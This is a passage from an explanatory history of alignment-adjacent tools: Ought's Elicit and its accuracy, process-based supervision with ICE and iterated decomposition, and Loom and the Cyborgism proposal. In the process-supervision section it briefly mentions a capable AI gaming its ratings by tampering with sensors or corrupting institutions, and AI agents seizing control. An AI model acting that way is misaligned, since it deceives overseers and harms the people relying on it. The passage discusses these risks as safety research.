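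Byun and Stuhlmüller compared Elicit with the alternatives of the time. Google Scholar returned fragments of sentences, so researchers had to open each paper to see if it addressed their question. GPT-3 on its own gave a fluent answer with no sources to check it against. Elicit fell between the two, giving a short answer for each paper with the abstract one click away. The comparison comes from Elicit's makers and rests on a few sample searches, but the tools did differ in design.

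### How often Elicit was wrong

Ought first tried to produce the one-sentence answers by few-shot prompting. The results were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some contained claims that the abstract did not support. Ought called the model "capable but unaligned" because GPT-3 was given the whole abstract and could have copied out the most relevant sentence. In late 2021 Ought switched to fine-tuning. The answers became clearer and more relevant, but at first the model fabricated claims even more often. Several rounds of training on better examples then reduced the fabrication.

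Ought's guide advised users to think of Elicit's generated text as "around 80-90% accurate". In reply to a reader who worried about wrong figures in medical research, Ought said that fine-tuning had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, "which is obviously still unacceptable". InstructGPT invented facts at roughly twice that rate in OpenAI's tests, though the tasks were different. Ought gave no test set or definition of an error for either statement, so both are best read as the developers' informed estimates.

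If each of eight takeaways in a table has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is only 43%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to 17%. Ought therefore told users to click on each row and check it against the abstract or the full paper.

The guide lists other weaknesses:

- Elicit sometimes missed the nuance of a paper or misunderstood what a number referred to.
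- It could not tell a trustworthy study from a bad one, and summarized both in the same way. Users had to judge from clues such as sample size, study type and published criticism.
- It worked best on empirical questions, especially those that randomized trials in medicine and social science address.
- A question worded to favour one side could turn up one-sided evidence, so Ought advised users to search for both sides.

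To check answers, Ought relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, evaluations by contractors, and its own use of Elicit for research.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested an early version of Elicit on a question he knew well, whether Google Scholar is enough by itself for a systematic review. Elicit found the key papers and summarized each correctly, but it did not explain why two papers from 2013 reached opposite conclusions. One of them, by Gehanno, had looked up the titles of papers already known to be relevant, which only tests whether Google Scholar contains them. Someone starting a review does not know the titles and has to search by keyword, where Google Scholar is much weaker. Tay's test was only one search by one expert, but it revealed an omission that checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch.

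### Who used it

According to Ought's plan, more than 1,500 people used Elicit each month in early 2022, and over 150 of them used it on more than five days a month. Of each month's users, 60% had used it in an earlier month. In a survey that February, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away; technology companies aim for 40% on this question. Respondents rated Elicit 7.8 out of 10 for finding papers, 7.1 for defining research questions, and lower for the other tasks in the survey.

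By August 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. Ought had not advertised and credited the growth to word of mouth. Users said Elicit saved them one to two hours a week. One had used it to refine the questions in a PhD proposal, another to answer a last-minute request for peer review, and a third to find figures for a forest-restoration grant.

Return visits are better evidence of usefulness than sign-ups, since people seldom go back to a tool that wastes their time. The estimates of hours saved are self-reports from people who chose to keep using Elicit. There is nothing to compare them to, and they leave out any time lost later to an uncaught mistake. Ought itself suggested that better tests could be to give Elicit to people with different levels of expertise and see whether anyone could tell their systematic reviews from those of experts, or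 to run a randomized trial with Elicit as the treatment. When asked in August 2022 how it knew Elicit was useful, Ought said it would probably do a more formal evaluation of this kind at some point.

Probably few of Elicit's users were alignment researchers. At least 8% of its 1,500 monthly users, or about 120 people, had ties to effective altruism or the rationality community. Much of the alignment field came from these communities, but their members also work on many other subjects. Ought's figures do not list alignment researchers separately. One LessWrong commenter found Elicit much more useful for general machine learning than for alignment. The commenter had mostly stopped using it for alignment questions after a few searches found nothing, apparently because Elicit did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. In April 2022 Ought said that it wanted to focus on supporting safety-related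 research but was "not doing this very well today".

### From non-profit to company

In 2022 Ought still relied on grants and was experimenting with donations from users. In April it said that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make Elicit a commercial success. In September 2023 it separated from Elicit, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of its staff moved there (Ought, 2023).

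Three independent board members decided to sell Elicit, with legal advice and an outside valuation. They were Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification; Owain Evans, who had co-written the report on Relay; and Owen Cotton-Barratt. The board argued that Elicit could raise far more money as a company, and that the sale also made financial sense because of Ought's shares in it. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years and might resume work if Elicit made a profit.

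Elicit raised $9 million at the time of the separation and reported more than 200,000 users a month, twenty times as many as in August 2022. A new version could gather answers from many papers, so a user could ask for all the known effects of creatine instead of reading a row for each study. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million and reported more than 400,000 monthly users. It said it would expand beyond academic research to help organizations of all kinds make evidence-based decisions. Ought's 2022 plan had tentatively scheduled a similar expansion for 2025 and after, but with researchers' own custom workflows as the step before it.

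In 2026, the menu on Elicit's website lists paper search, literature reviews, alerts and research reports, and the industries it lists are pharmaceuticals, academia, medical technology and consumer goods. According to an Oregon State University library guide, Elicit now searches PubMed, OpenAlex and a register of clinical trials as well as Semantic Scholar. These sources mainly cover published science, and they cover medicine especially well.

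Much of the advice to users has stayed the same since 2022, although the models have changed completely. Elicit still warns that it can miss the nuance of a paper or misunderstand what a source refers to. SMU Libraries, Tay's institution, says that the papers Elicit cites are real but that it may misstate their findings. The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki recommends Elicit for the early stages of a review, such as scoping a topic and finding a first set of papers, and suggests talking to a librarian before using it.

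## 2022: Ought breaks research questions into steps for language models

Elicit put every question through the same few steps, and Ought argued in its April 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that AI systems in general should work more like this. Ought said that the post contained almost no new ideas, and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

In a process-based system, developers split a task into steps that people can understand, and they check or train each step separately. In an outcome-based system, the only feedback is on the final result, and training adjusts all the parts together to improve it. For example, developers could build an outcome-based program that answers questions from the web by training one network to go straight from question to answer. For a process-based version, they would train one model to write search queries,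 another to pick out relevant passages and a third to summarize them, each on examples of people doing that step well. OpenAI's WebGPT combined the two approaches, since it searched in visible steps but learned whichever queries led to highly rated answers.

A system can have separate parts without being process-based. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how a move changes it, and one that evaluates positions and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so the second network doesn't have to contain anything a person would recognize as a model of the game.

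### Why Ought wanted to check the steps

Ought's first reason for breaking questions into steps was that the results of some tasks come too late to learn from. Engineers had not watched similar telescopes succeed, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan. Ought thought that long-range forecasting, policy and alignment research also depend on sound reasoning in advance. It feared that AI would get better at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, but remain little help with long-term decisions.

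The second reason was safety. People may reward answers that only look good, as Ought had warned in 2019, and a much more capable system might raise its ratings by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought argued that such failures are less likely if people understand the purpose of each part and no single part does much work that people can't see.

Ought called this "safety by construction", which is too strong. Each step still runs on a neural network that nobody fully understands, and a single step can look right to the person checking it but be wrong. Ought acknowledged that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent.

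### Training on outcomes may work better

Ought itself raised the main objection to its proposal, which is that developers can almost always improve a system's score on a given measure by training all its steps together, and the steps then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced early structured systems because they worked much better.

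Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems would protect themselves by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of their parts. One reader asked why anyone running such a system would include that rule, given the pressure to improve results. The reader thought reusing parts was a more promising defence. For example, someone building a robotic arm can combine a general vision network with a general action network, which is probably cheaper than training a new network for the whole job. Another reader doubted that complicated step-by-step systems are easier to understand, and suggested that people might better spend their limited time specifying the outcome they want.

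In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on outcomes with feedback on reasoning steps for school-style maths problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They found that outcome feedback was enough to get correct final answers and took less labelling. Feedback on the steps, or something close to it, helped when the reasoning also had to be right. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. This agrees with Ought's advice, but maths problems have answer keys, so the experiment could not test the long-range tasks that Ought cared about most.

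Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, was more pessimistic in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). He thought the method might not reduce the performance of the AI of the time, and might even improve it, but he expected the loss to become very large as AI approached the ability to transform the world. He wrote that if each step allows only a little hidden computation, he stops worrying that the AI will turn on its users, but he also doubts that it can get much useful work done. This problem especially affects Ought's proposal, which relies on keeping the hidden part of each step small.

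### Programs that call a model many times

Ought believed that process-based systems had a chance of succeeding only if developers had good tools for building them. On 6 October, Ought (2022) announced that it had released two such tools, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) and a tutorial called the Factored Cognition Primer.

ICE is a free Python library for writing and debugging programs that call a language model many times. It records each call as the program runs, including the exact prompt, the model's reply and any intermediate values the developer wants to keep. The developer can view the calls in a browser as a tree or a table, or read one call in full. In a run with a thousand calls, for example, the developer can list only those that judged a paragraph and look for the one that went wrong. A person can also take the model's place and type the answers, much as participants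 did in Ought's earlier experiments.

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) calls these programs recipes. In one recipe, GPT-3 itself splits up the question, which Elicit could not yet do. The prompt calls for two to five subquestions that make sense on their own. Given "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", GPT-3 wrote subquestions about what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, and what its benefits and side effects are. The recipe then has GPT-3 answer each subquestion separately and places the answers in a new prompt above the original question.

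Without subquestions, GPT-3 answered that creatine had been shown to improve cognition in people with dementia. Its answer was that the evidence was mixed with one layer of subquestions and inconclusive with two. If every question produces five subquestions, two layers require 37 calls to the model, 31 to answer questions and 6 to generate subquestions.

The later answers sound more careful, but the tutorial does not compare them with the research, and GPT-3 answered without access to any papers. The question was also split poorly, since the third subquestion only rewords it and the first two cover definitions that most people asking it would already know.

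### "Was there a placebo?"

Ought had more success with questions about a single paper, such as whether a medical trial had used a placebo. A placebo imitates the real treatment but lacks its active ingredient. It keeps participants from knowing which treatment they received, so comparing a treatment with a placebo usually gives stronger evidence than comparing it with no treatment.

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe how their final program answered the question for a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania. The program looked for the answer both by examining the trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments) and by going through the trial's paper paragraph by paragraph.

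| Question | How the program answered it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Was there a placebo?** | Combined the verdicts from the arms and the paragraphs | Yes |
| **Judging by the arms?** | Combined the next four answers | Unclear |
| What were the arms? | Compared paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones, then answered from those | Azithromycin and placebo |
| What did each arm receive? | Found relevant paragraphs for each arm in the same way | The antibiotic, or the same liquid without it in an identical bottle |
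| Does either arm look like a placebo? | Asked the model, given the descriptions of the arms | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Asked the model a follow-up question | Yes |
| **Judging by the paragraphs?** | Combined the answers for single paragraphs | Yes |
| Does this paragraph show that there was a placebo? | Asked the model once for every paragraph | Yes for one, unclear for another, and so on |

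One paragraph stated that the placebo was "bottled and labeled identically to azithromycin", which made the last question easy. Ordinary code then combined the answers for the paragraphs. The verdict was yes only if at least one paragraph indicated a placebo and none indicated that there was no placebo.

In the part about the arms, the model wrongly answered that participants could tell which arm they were in, although the bottles looked the same. The program therefore treated the evidence from the arms as unclear. According to ICE's records, this happened every time the model classified an arm as placebo. Ought had copied this part from how its staff read papers, but it added almost nothing to the program's accuracy.

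### Finding the step that fails

Ought built the program using a method it called iterated decomposition. Developers start with a very simple breakdown of the task into steps and run it on papers for which they already know the answers. When an answer is wrong, they look through the recorded steps to find the one that failed, fix it and run the program again.

Ought started from the method Elicit then used to answer questions about full papers. The ranking model monoT5 chose the most relevant paragraph, and the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. Ought tested this method and its replacements on papers it had set aside. Two hired workers each wrote their own answers, and Ought's staff then settled the correct ones, often changing the workers' versions substantially.

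Elicit's method correctly identified whether a trial used a placebo in 71% of 48 trials. The 14 trials it got wrong all used one. In each, monoT5 had missed the passage that showed this most clearly, and in ten it had found no sign of a placebo. Because the errors came from relying on one paragraph, Ought changed the program to run the question on every paragraph, which raised accuracy to 98% (47 of 48).

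Describing the placebo was harder. From a study of the hormone oxytocin, monoT5 chose a passage that mentioned only a "placebo-controlled" approach. The paper described the placebo elsewhere, as a nasal spray with all the ingredients except oxytocin. When the program answered from several relevant paragraphs instead of one, it described 13 of 20 placebos correctly, compared with 5 of 20 for Elicit's method.

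Reppert and colleagues also tried a much simpler program that looked for keywords. It answered no if it found a term such as "open-label", meaning that participants know what they are getting, and otherwise answered yes if it found a word like "placebo". It was right for 94% of trials, only two fewer trials than the program that could call a model hundreds of times. But it described only 2 of the 20 placebos correctly, so language models were clearly useful for that part of the task.

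### Who stuck to the treatment?

The second group of tasks was to name the experiments in a paper, name the arms of each experiment, and report how well participants in each arm kept to the treatment (adherence). Elicit's method got 53% of 135 adherence answers right. A program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, because the papers gave no information about adherence for 79 of the 135 arms.

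Most of the errors again came from choosing the wrong text. In 51 of 64 wrong answers, the program reported that the paper did not mention adherence when it did. When Ought supplied the correct passages, accuracy rose to 77%.

Ought therefore replaced monoT5 with text-davinci-002. The program showed the model one paragraph at a time and measured how likely it was to reply, "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt." If this reply was unlikely, the paragraph probably contained something relevant.

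The program calculates the score by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's n tokens and taking the nth root. If a reply has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the score is its square root, 0.6. Taking the root gives a typical probability per token, so the score does not shrink just because a reply is long.

The program now found 76% of the relevant paragraphs instead of 9%, partly because it could choose more than one. Accuracy on adherence rose to 61%. The model still sometimes left out important details, such as the figures when it reported that compliance was good. Ought added examples of good answers to the prompt, and accuracy reached 70%.

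Adding steps did not always help. Ought tried checking the chosen paragraphs a second time to discard unnecessary ones and, separately, adding missing context to each paragraph. Each change, made before the examples were added, lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%.

Ought tested the method outside medicine on 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of readers' questions about natural language processing papers. The new way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding examples raised it to 69%.

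| Task | Answers tested | Elicit's method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the arms? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

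These gains are large and appeared in two quite different fields. They are weaker evidence for splitting up reasoning, because much of the improvement came from finding the right passages in papers too long for the model. Adding example answers to the prompt, which does not divide the task into steps, accounted for 9 of the 17 percentage points gained on adherence and 14 of the 31 gained on QASPER. Models that can read a whole paper at once may gain less from this kind of program.

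Ought's developers also had the correct answers and used them to find the failing steps. Nobody has the correct answers for a thirty-year forecast or an open question in alignment. The case studies support the claim that visible steps make a program easier to repair, but did not test whether people can rely on the steps when they cannot check the result.

### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps, each has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps it falls to 36%. For all ten steps to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

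Not every step in a program has to be correct, however. In the placebo program, several paragraphs might each reveal a placebo, so the model could miss one and the program could still answer correctly. But if the model wrongly read a single paragraph as ruling out a placebo, that reading would override all the others. The program's 98% accuracy suggests that this rarely happened.

A model can also get each step right and then fail to combine the answers correctly. Reppert and colleagues cite an experiment by Press and colleagues in which models that answered all the subquestions correctly still got the main question wrong about 40% of the time.

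Checking each step can reduce errors. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong steps in the ten-step example, never rejects a correct one, and has the model redo each rejected step once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then ends up right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the chance that all ten are right rises from 60% to 89%. The benefit is smaller if the checker tends to miss the mistakes that the model makes, which is likely when one model does both jobs.

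In Stuhlmüller and colleagues' example, GPT-3 did poorly at checking a correct answer. Beth bakes 8 dozen cookies, or 96, and shares them equally among 16 people, so each gets 6. Shown only the answer, GPT-3 gave it a 7% chance of being correct. With the reasoning included, this rose to 32%. When GPT-3 evaluated the four steps one at a time, it gave them probabilities of 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%, which multiply to 18%. All four steps were correct, but a program that discarded every step rated below 60% would have thrown out two of them.

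A person can often do better with the same written steps. When GPT-3 tried the cookie problem itself, it answered 12. Its working showed that it had counted eight batches of 24 cookies instead of eight dozen cookies, a mistake that a person reading the steps could quickly find.

### What became of the idea

Reppert and colleagues expected that language models would eventually split up the tasks, find the errors and fix the programs themselves, while people could still in principle follow the work. ICE is still available, and its Ecosyste.ms directory entry, *Interactive Composition Explorer*, lists its last recorded update as April 2025.

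Byrnes attributes a related version of process supervision to the writer Holden Karnofsky. Since about January 2025, it has also been known as MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". People judge each action an AI system proposes by whether it seems like a good idea, and training never rewards the system for what happens after the action is carried out. The system therefore doesn't learn to seek power through being rewarded for the results. Unlike Ought's plan, MONA doesn't make the system's reasoning visible. As Byrnes describes it, the AI could think for five hours without anyone being able to see its reasoning, as long as it had no contact with the outside world during that time and people judged the action it then proposed.

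## 2021 to 2022: Loom and branching interfaces to GPT-3

Ought's programs called GPT-3 many times to arrive at one well-supported answer. Some people who used GPT-3 to write fiction instead asked for many continuations of the same text, because they found the differences useful. Reynolds and McDonell presented this approach at a workshop in April 2021, after several months of building and testing writing interfaces.

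### One prompt, many continuations

An ordinary text box shows only one of the vast number of completions a model could produce for a prompt. Reynolds and McDonell proposed keeping several completions, continuing each several times, and repeating the process. They called the resulting tree a multiverse, after the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch of reality.

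The physics adds little, because a branching tree can be described without quantum mechanics. A chess program that rates every legal move, for example, also defines a branching tree of possible games. The paper's distinction between two reasons why continuations differ is more useful. The same situation can develop in several ways, as when a hero may or may not escape. The text can also leave the present situation open. If a story has not settled whether a mentor is good or evil, some continuations will treat the mentor as good and others as evil.

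A writer who reads several continuations can therefore find ambiguities in their own text. This could help with research drafts too. If a draft sentence mentions "the model", and the phrase refers to an AI system in five of eight continuations but to the researcher's theory in the other three, the researcher knows that the sentence needs rewriting.

### From AI Dungeon to Loom

The best-known interface of this kind is Loom, created by a pseudonymous writer called Janus. In an appendix to the LessWrong post *Cyborgism* (NicholasKees and janus, 2023), Janus says they had no direct access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. They spent hours a day on it, mostly letting the model write historical simulations that soon turned into surrealism or horror.

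Janus learned that GPT-3's first attempt was usually far worse than the best of many. Each retry took about 15 seconds, and AI Dungeon kept only one continuation of a text. Janus first saved the alternatives in linked documents, which soon became unmanageable, and later copied them into a diagram. They then built a web application that ran many AI Dungeon games in parallel and showed up to a dozen completions at once. After OpenAI gave Janus access to its API, they built Loom.

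The multiverse analogy apparently helped inspire Loom, according to *Language models are multiverse generators*, a LessWrong post that recommends Janus's essay of the same name. Janus gives more weight to the practical difficulty of storing branches. Reynolds and McDonell likewise report that demand for a branching tool came from people who were using GPT-3 as an ordinary writing assistant and wanted a better way to organize its output.

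### How Loom works

Loom's code is public. On its project page, socketteer, in *loom*, describes the program as experimental, unstable and poorly documented.

In Loom, each passage of text is a node in a tree. The user writes a prompt, chooses a number N and presses a key. Loom requests N completions from GPT-3 and attaches each one to the prompt as a child. The user can then select any node and generate N children from it.

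Loom's read view shows a node and everything above it as one continuous text, while its tree view draws the nodes and their connections. Users can collapse, delete or move a branch, or "hoist" a node, which makes Loom treat it as the root and hide the rest. They can edit a passage in place or save the edited version beside the original. Bookmarks and chapters help them navigate large trees.

Suppose a researcher starts with "A system trained to please its overseers may" and generates four continuations. The third is promising but has one wrong word, so the researcher corrects the word and generates four more continuations from there. If this branch proves unhelpful, the researcher can return to the second continuation, which Loom has kept.

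**Hidden memory.** To work around GPT-3's short context window, Loom lets users attach a memory to a node. The model receives this text, but it does not appear in the story. Memories can differ between nodes, so one might state that the mentor is a traitor in one branch, and another that the mentor is loyal in a different branch. Reynolds and McDonell found that their users needed surprisingly few of these reminders, because they could keep a long story consistent by discarding continuations that contradicted it.

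The **block multiverse** view plots likely continuations as blocks, with larger blocks for more probable tokens. In the earlier example, "The researcher opened the" could continue with "paper" (0.6), "door" (0.3) or "window" (0.1). If "slowly" has a probability of 0.2 after "door", its block has a size of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Clicking on "door" enlarges that block to fill the plot. Loom divides the sizes of the blocks inside it by 0.3, so "slowly" grows from 0.06 to 0.2, and the user can plot further continuations from there. Users can also enter their own continuation, which Loom colours black, to see what probability the model assigns it.

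The plot can show options that random draws would probably miss. A continuation with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing at least once in eight completions.

Reynolds and McDonell also describe adaptive branching, which opens new branches only where the model is uncertain. At each point, the program draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it might draw "paper" and then "door", which together have a probability of 0.9, and open two branches. Where a single token has a probability of 99%, it usually opens only one branch, since forcing a second would produce nonsense.

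### Why selection is powerful

A tree grows much faster than anyone can read it. With four children per node, the numbers are as follows:

| Levels | Paths through the full tree | Passages in the full tree | Passages read by a user who follows one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 84 | 12 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,364 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,398,100 | 40 |

A user who follows one path through five levels reads four passages at each level, or 20 in all. Loom doesn't have to generate the other 1,344 passages in the full tree, because it adds new ones only where the user asks for them.

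Information theory measures such choices in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among eight equally likely options supplies three bits, because 2³ = 8. Ten such choices supply 30 bits, enough to single out one of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences of choices. The figure is lower if some options are more likely than others. A user who picks the first passage half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other seven supplies 2.4 bits per choice.

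Suppose that only one in eight passages stays on the researcher's subject. Without intervention, the chance that ten passages in a row stay on it is one in 1.07 billion. A researcher who selects a passage that does so at each step provides thirty bits of selection over the ten steps, and needs an average of eight attempts per step, or about 80 in total. Some steps will need more, since eight attempts have only a 66% chance of including a suitable passage. Raising that chance to 99% takes 35 attempts.

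Janus works in this way and calls it "manual iterative rejection sampling". They generate from fewer than five completions on average to more than a hundred at each step, depending on the situation, and rarely go more than a paragraph before branching again. Janus often writes only half a sentence or a single word between selections. Their largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300.

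### Who wrote the result?

Measured in bits, the user contributes very little. In the three-word example, each random draw settles about 1.3 bits. At that rate, ten passages of 100 tokens each contain about 1,300 bits of choices, and the user's 30 bits are about 2% of that. But this count doesn't measure how much each choice matters. The user's choices may settle what an essay argues, while most of the random draws settle its wording. The count also leaves out everything the model learned in training, including grammar, facts and arguments.

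The writer Ted Chiang, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says that art comes from making many choices. He roughly estimates that writing a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while writing a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. A Loom user who branches every hundred words would make another hundred choices over the whole story. The total of about two hundred is still far less than Chiang expects of a writer, though choosing among whole paragraphs may count for more than choosing a word.

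*Language Ex Machina* is an essay about language and machines that Janus produced with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model. Apart from small edits, the model wrote the text, starting from the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code", and Janus selected the branches. Janus told a reader that most of the ideas were theirs, or too close to theirs to be an accident, even though they wrote almost none of the words. They also credit the essay with introducing them to a new idea, an analogy between quantum measurement and drawing text from a model, so their contribution included recognizing good ideas they had not thought of.

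Several readers told Janus that the essay was one of the most profound things they had ever read. Another called it "fog" and objected to its invented links and a made-up quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman. Janus had told readers in an introductory note that everything in the essay was there for a reason, though not all of it was literally true, but the critic would not accept this on Janus's word.

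The critic's objection matters more for research than for fiction. A Loom user can reject only the errors they notice, and a user who keeps choosing the most striking of eight passages selects for striking claims, whether or not they are true. Ought had the same worry about training AI on people's ratings, but researchers using Loom can mislead themselves this way even if no model is trained on their choices.

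### From stories to alignment

Reynolds and McDonell designed their interface for fiction. Users could join separate branches of a story, or loop a branch back to an earlier point for a plot about time travel. Five people tested it and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories. Three reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before.

The tests also showed that users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model when text was easy to generate but hard to edit or rearrange. Design flaws could easily damage their sense that the work was their own. Reynolds and McDonell responded by adding tools for editing and rearranging text, and notes that users could keep outside the tree.

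Janus also started with exploration, and only later used GPT-3 to think about alignment. They used it to draft Alignment Forum posts from outlines, stage discussions with simulated alignment researchers, and generate comments on their drafts. They found GPT-3 good at inventing complicated alignment proposals in the style of Paul Christiano. When a collaborator suggested an idea, Janus would answer that GPT had suggested it days or even months earlier, and this became a running joke.

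Janus wrote in 2023 that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for their alignment research because it was too weak. They thought the indirect benefits were much larger, and their main example was "Simulators", a 2022 post that influenced how many alignment researchers think about language models. It describes a base model as a simulator, which predicts how a text will develop, much as a weather model predicts how a storm will. The model can write a character who pursues a goal without pursuing that goal itself.

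Janus says that the concepts in "Simulators" came from long, open-ended use of GPT-3, but that GPT-3 did little to help write the post. In a comment on *Language Ex Machina*, they say that generating that essay's tree helped them form and express many ideas central to the series that "Simulators" began. Janus seems to have used Loom to observe the model and develop ideas, which they then wrote up mostly without it.

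Janus also says they wrote about chain-of-thought prompting in 2020, about two years before it became widely known. This technique has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about it early, which suggests that hours of practice mattered more than the interface.

All of this evidence is testimony from the people who built the tools and a few testers. Neither Reynolds and McDonell nor Janus compared Loom with an ordinary text box. One could test Loom fairly by giving researchers the same open question and the same amount of time, letting half of them use Loom, and having judges rate the ideas without knowing who used it. This test might still miss the benefit Janus values most, an understanding of language models that develops over months.

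### Cyborgism turns a habit into a proposal

In February 2023 *Cyborgism* proposed Janus's way of working as a strategy for alignment research. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI alignment company, had coined the name. A "cyborg" here is a person who steers a base model so closely that it works as an extension of their thinking. The person sets all the goals and uses the model for its knowledge, speed and variety.

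The proposal was partly a reply to OpenAI's plan to hand over more and more alignment research to AI assistants. NicholasKees and Janus argued that base models make poor assistants, and that fixing their weaknesses would bring developers closer to powerful autonomous agents, which they expected to take control from humanity by default. They preferred to put the same weaknesses to use:

| Weakness in an assistant | Use to a researcher |
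|---|---|
| The model has no goal and drifts off course | A small edit can turn it towards any line of thought |
| It loses track of a long text | It can look at a problem afresh whenever the researcher changes the prompt |
| It has little sense of its real situation | It readily takes on different roles and reasons from false assumptions |
| The quality of its output varies widely | The researcher can keep the rare excellent passage |

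Invented numbers can illustrate the last row. Suppose a dependable model always writes passages worth 6 out of 10, while an erratic one writes a 9 one time in ten and a 2 otherwise. Someone who reads only one passage is better off with the dependable model, because the erratic one averages 2.7. Someone willing to read twenty passages from the erratic model has an 88% chance of finding a 9. The erratic model loses this advantage if the reader cannot tell a 9 from a 2, a serious difficulty in a field with few agreed standards.

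Janus used base models almost exclusively because Loom depends on varied completions. Training on human preferences makes a model more dependable but reduces the variety of its output, and Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* describes this effect as severe. If eight completions are nearly identical, choosing among them does very little to steer the text.

*Cyborgism* called for developers to build more tools like Loom, such as ones that estimate how certain the model is or show which earlier words it is using. It also called for alignment researchers to train with these tools until they could predict and steer a model's behaviour. The post's more speculative suggestions included models fine-tuned on one person's writing and prompts containing recordings of brain activity.

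The post describes several ways the plan could fail. Much of the evidence was anecdotal, so the tools might make little difference. Developers might record how people steer a model and then train a model to do the steering, which would produce the kind of agent the authors wanted to avoid. They worried most about dual use, since people working to make AI more capable could use the same tools. Avoiding public demonstrations or keeping code private might help, but the authors expected such barriers to work worst for the most effective tools.

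### Objections and replies

One commenter cited Amdahl's law to argue that the human would be the bottleneck. If a tool makes a share p of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − p) times as fast, so speeding up half of the work can at most double the pace. The commenter would have been very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%, which would require removing a third of the work. Another reader agreed that fully automated systems would eventually outperform human-steered AI, but thought it worth finding out how far human-steered AI could go.

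The law is about doing the same work faster, while *Cyborgism* describes a hope for kinds of thinking that researchers could not do before. The objection only partly applies to that hope, but the hope is also harder to test. Loom also adds work, because somebody has to read the branches.

Other readers doubted that the human would stay in control. One said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Someone replied that this was important and that working it out was the whole point of the proposal. Another reader, who was enthusiastic about cyborgism, thought the unqualified claim that only the human steers was false. The model determines which eight passages the user sees, and the user can select only from those.

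A commenter who had tracked branches with version-control software warned of losing sleep, becoming immersed and following the model into despair. Janus agreed that cyborgism carries psychological risks and recommended it only for healthy, resilient people. They also thought Loom offers some protection, because the user can see several other replies a character might equally well have written, which makes it easier not to take a hurtful one personally.

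*Cyborgism* suggested that alignment researchers, unlike a company, need not worry about embarrassing output. A reader objected that a model which writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" without being asked to play a role has a false picture of the world, and that this should worry anyone who wants to think with it.

One reader tried Loom because of the post and found it fun but sometimes frustrating. The reader was told in reply that the open-source version was old and hard to use, and that the newer versions were proprietary or not open to the public. Few outsiders could therefore check the claims about Loom by using it the way Janus did.

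### Branching interfaces since then

*The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023) reports that participants in two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, worked on cyborgism in 2023. In July 2024 NicholasKees and Sofia Vanhanen published a post about another interface, Pantheon, and LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page lists the post as related. LessWrong posts were still linking to the original proposal in April 2026, which shows continuing interest in the idea but not how many alignment researchers work this way.

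Loom has become easier to obtain. The documentation for a later alpha release, *loom*, has guides to pruning, splicing and searching trees and to connecting different models. The original program can now run models on the user's own computer, and its instructions use a base version of Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Users of local models don't need a company's permission, which everyone who built on GPT-3 needed.

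Another developer, cosmicoptima, made a version of Loom for the note-taking program Obsidian. A keystroke generates several continuations from the cursor's position, and a sidebar shows the tree. About two years after this version was created, SourcePulse's *loom* page listed it as having 303 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub use to bookmark projects they like. This suggests a small following, though people can star a program without using it.

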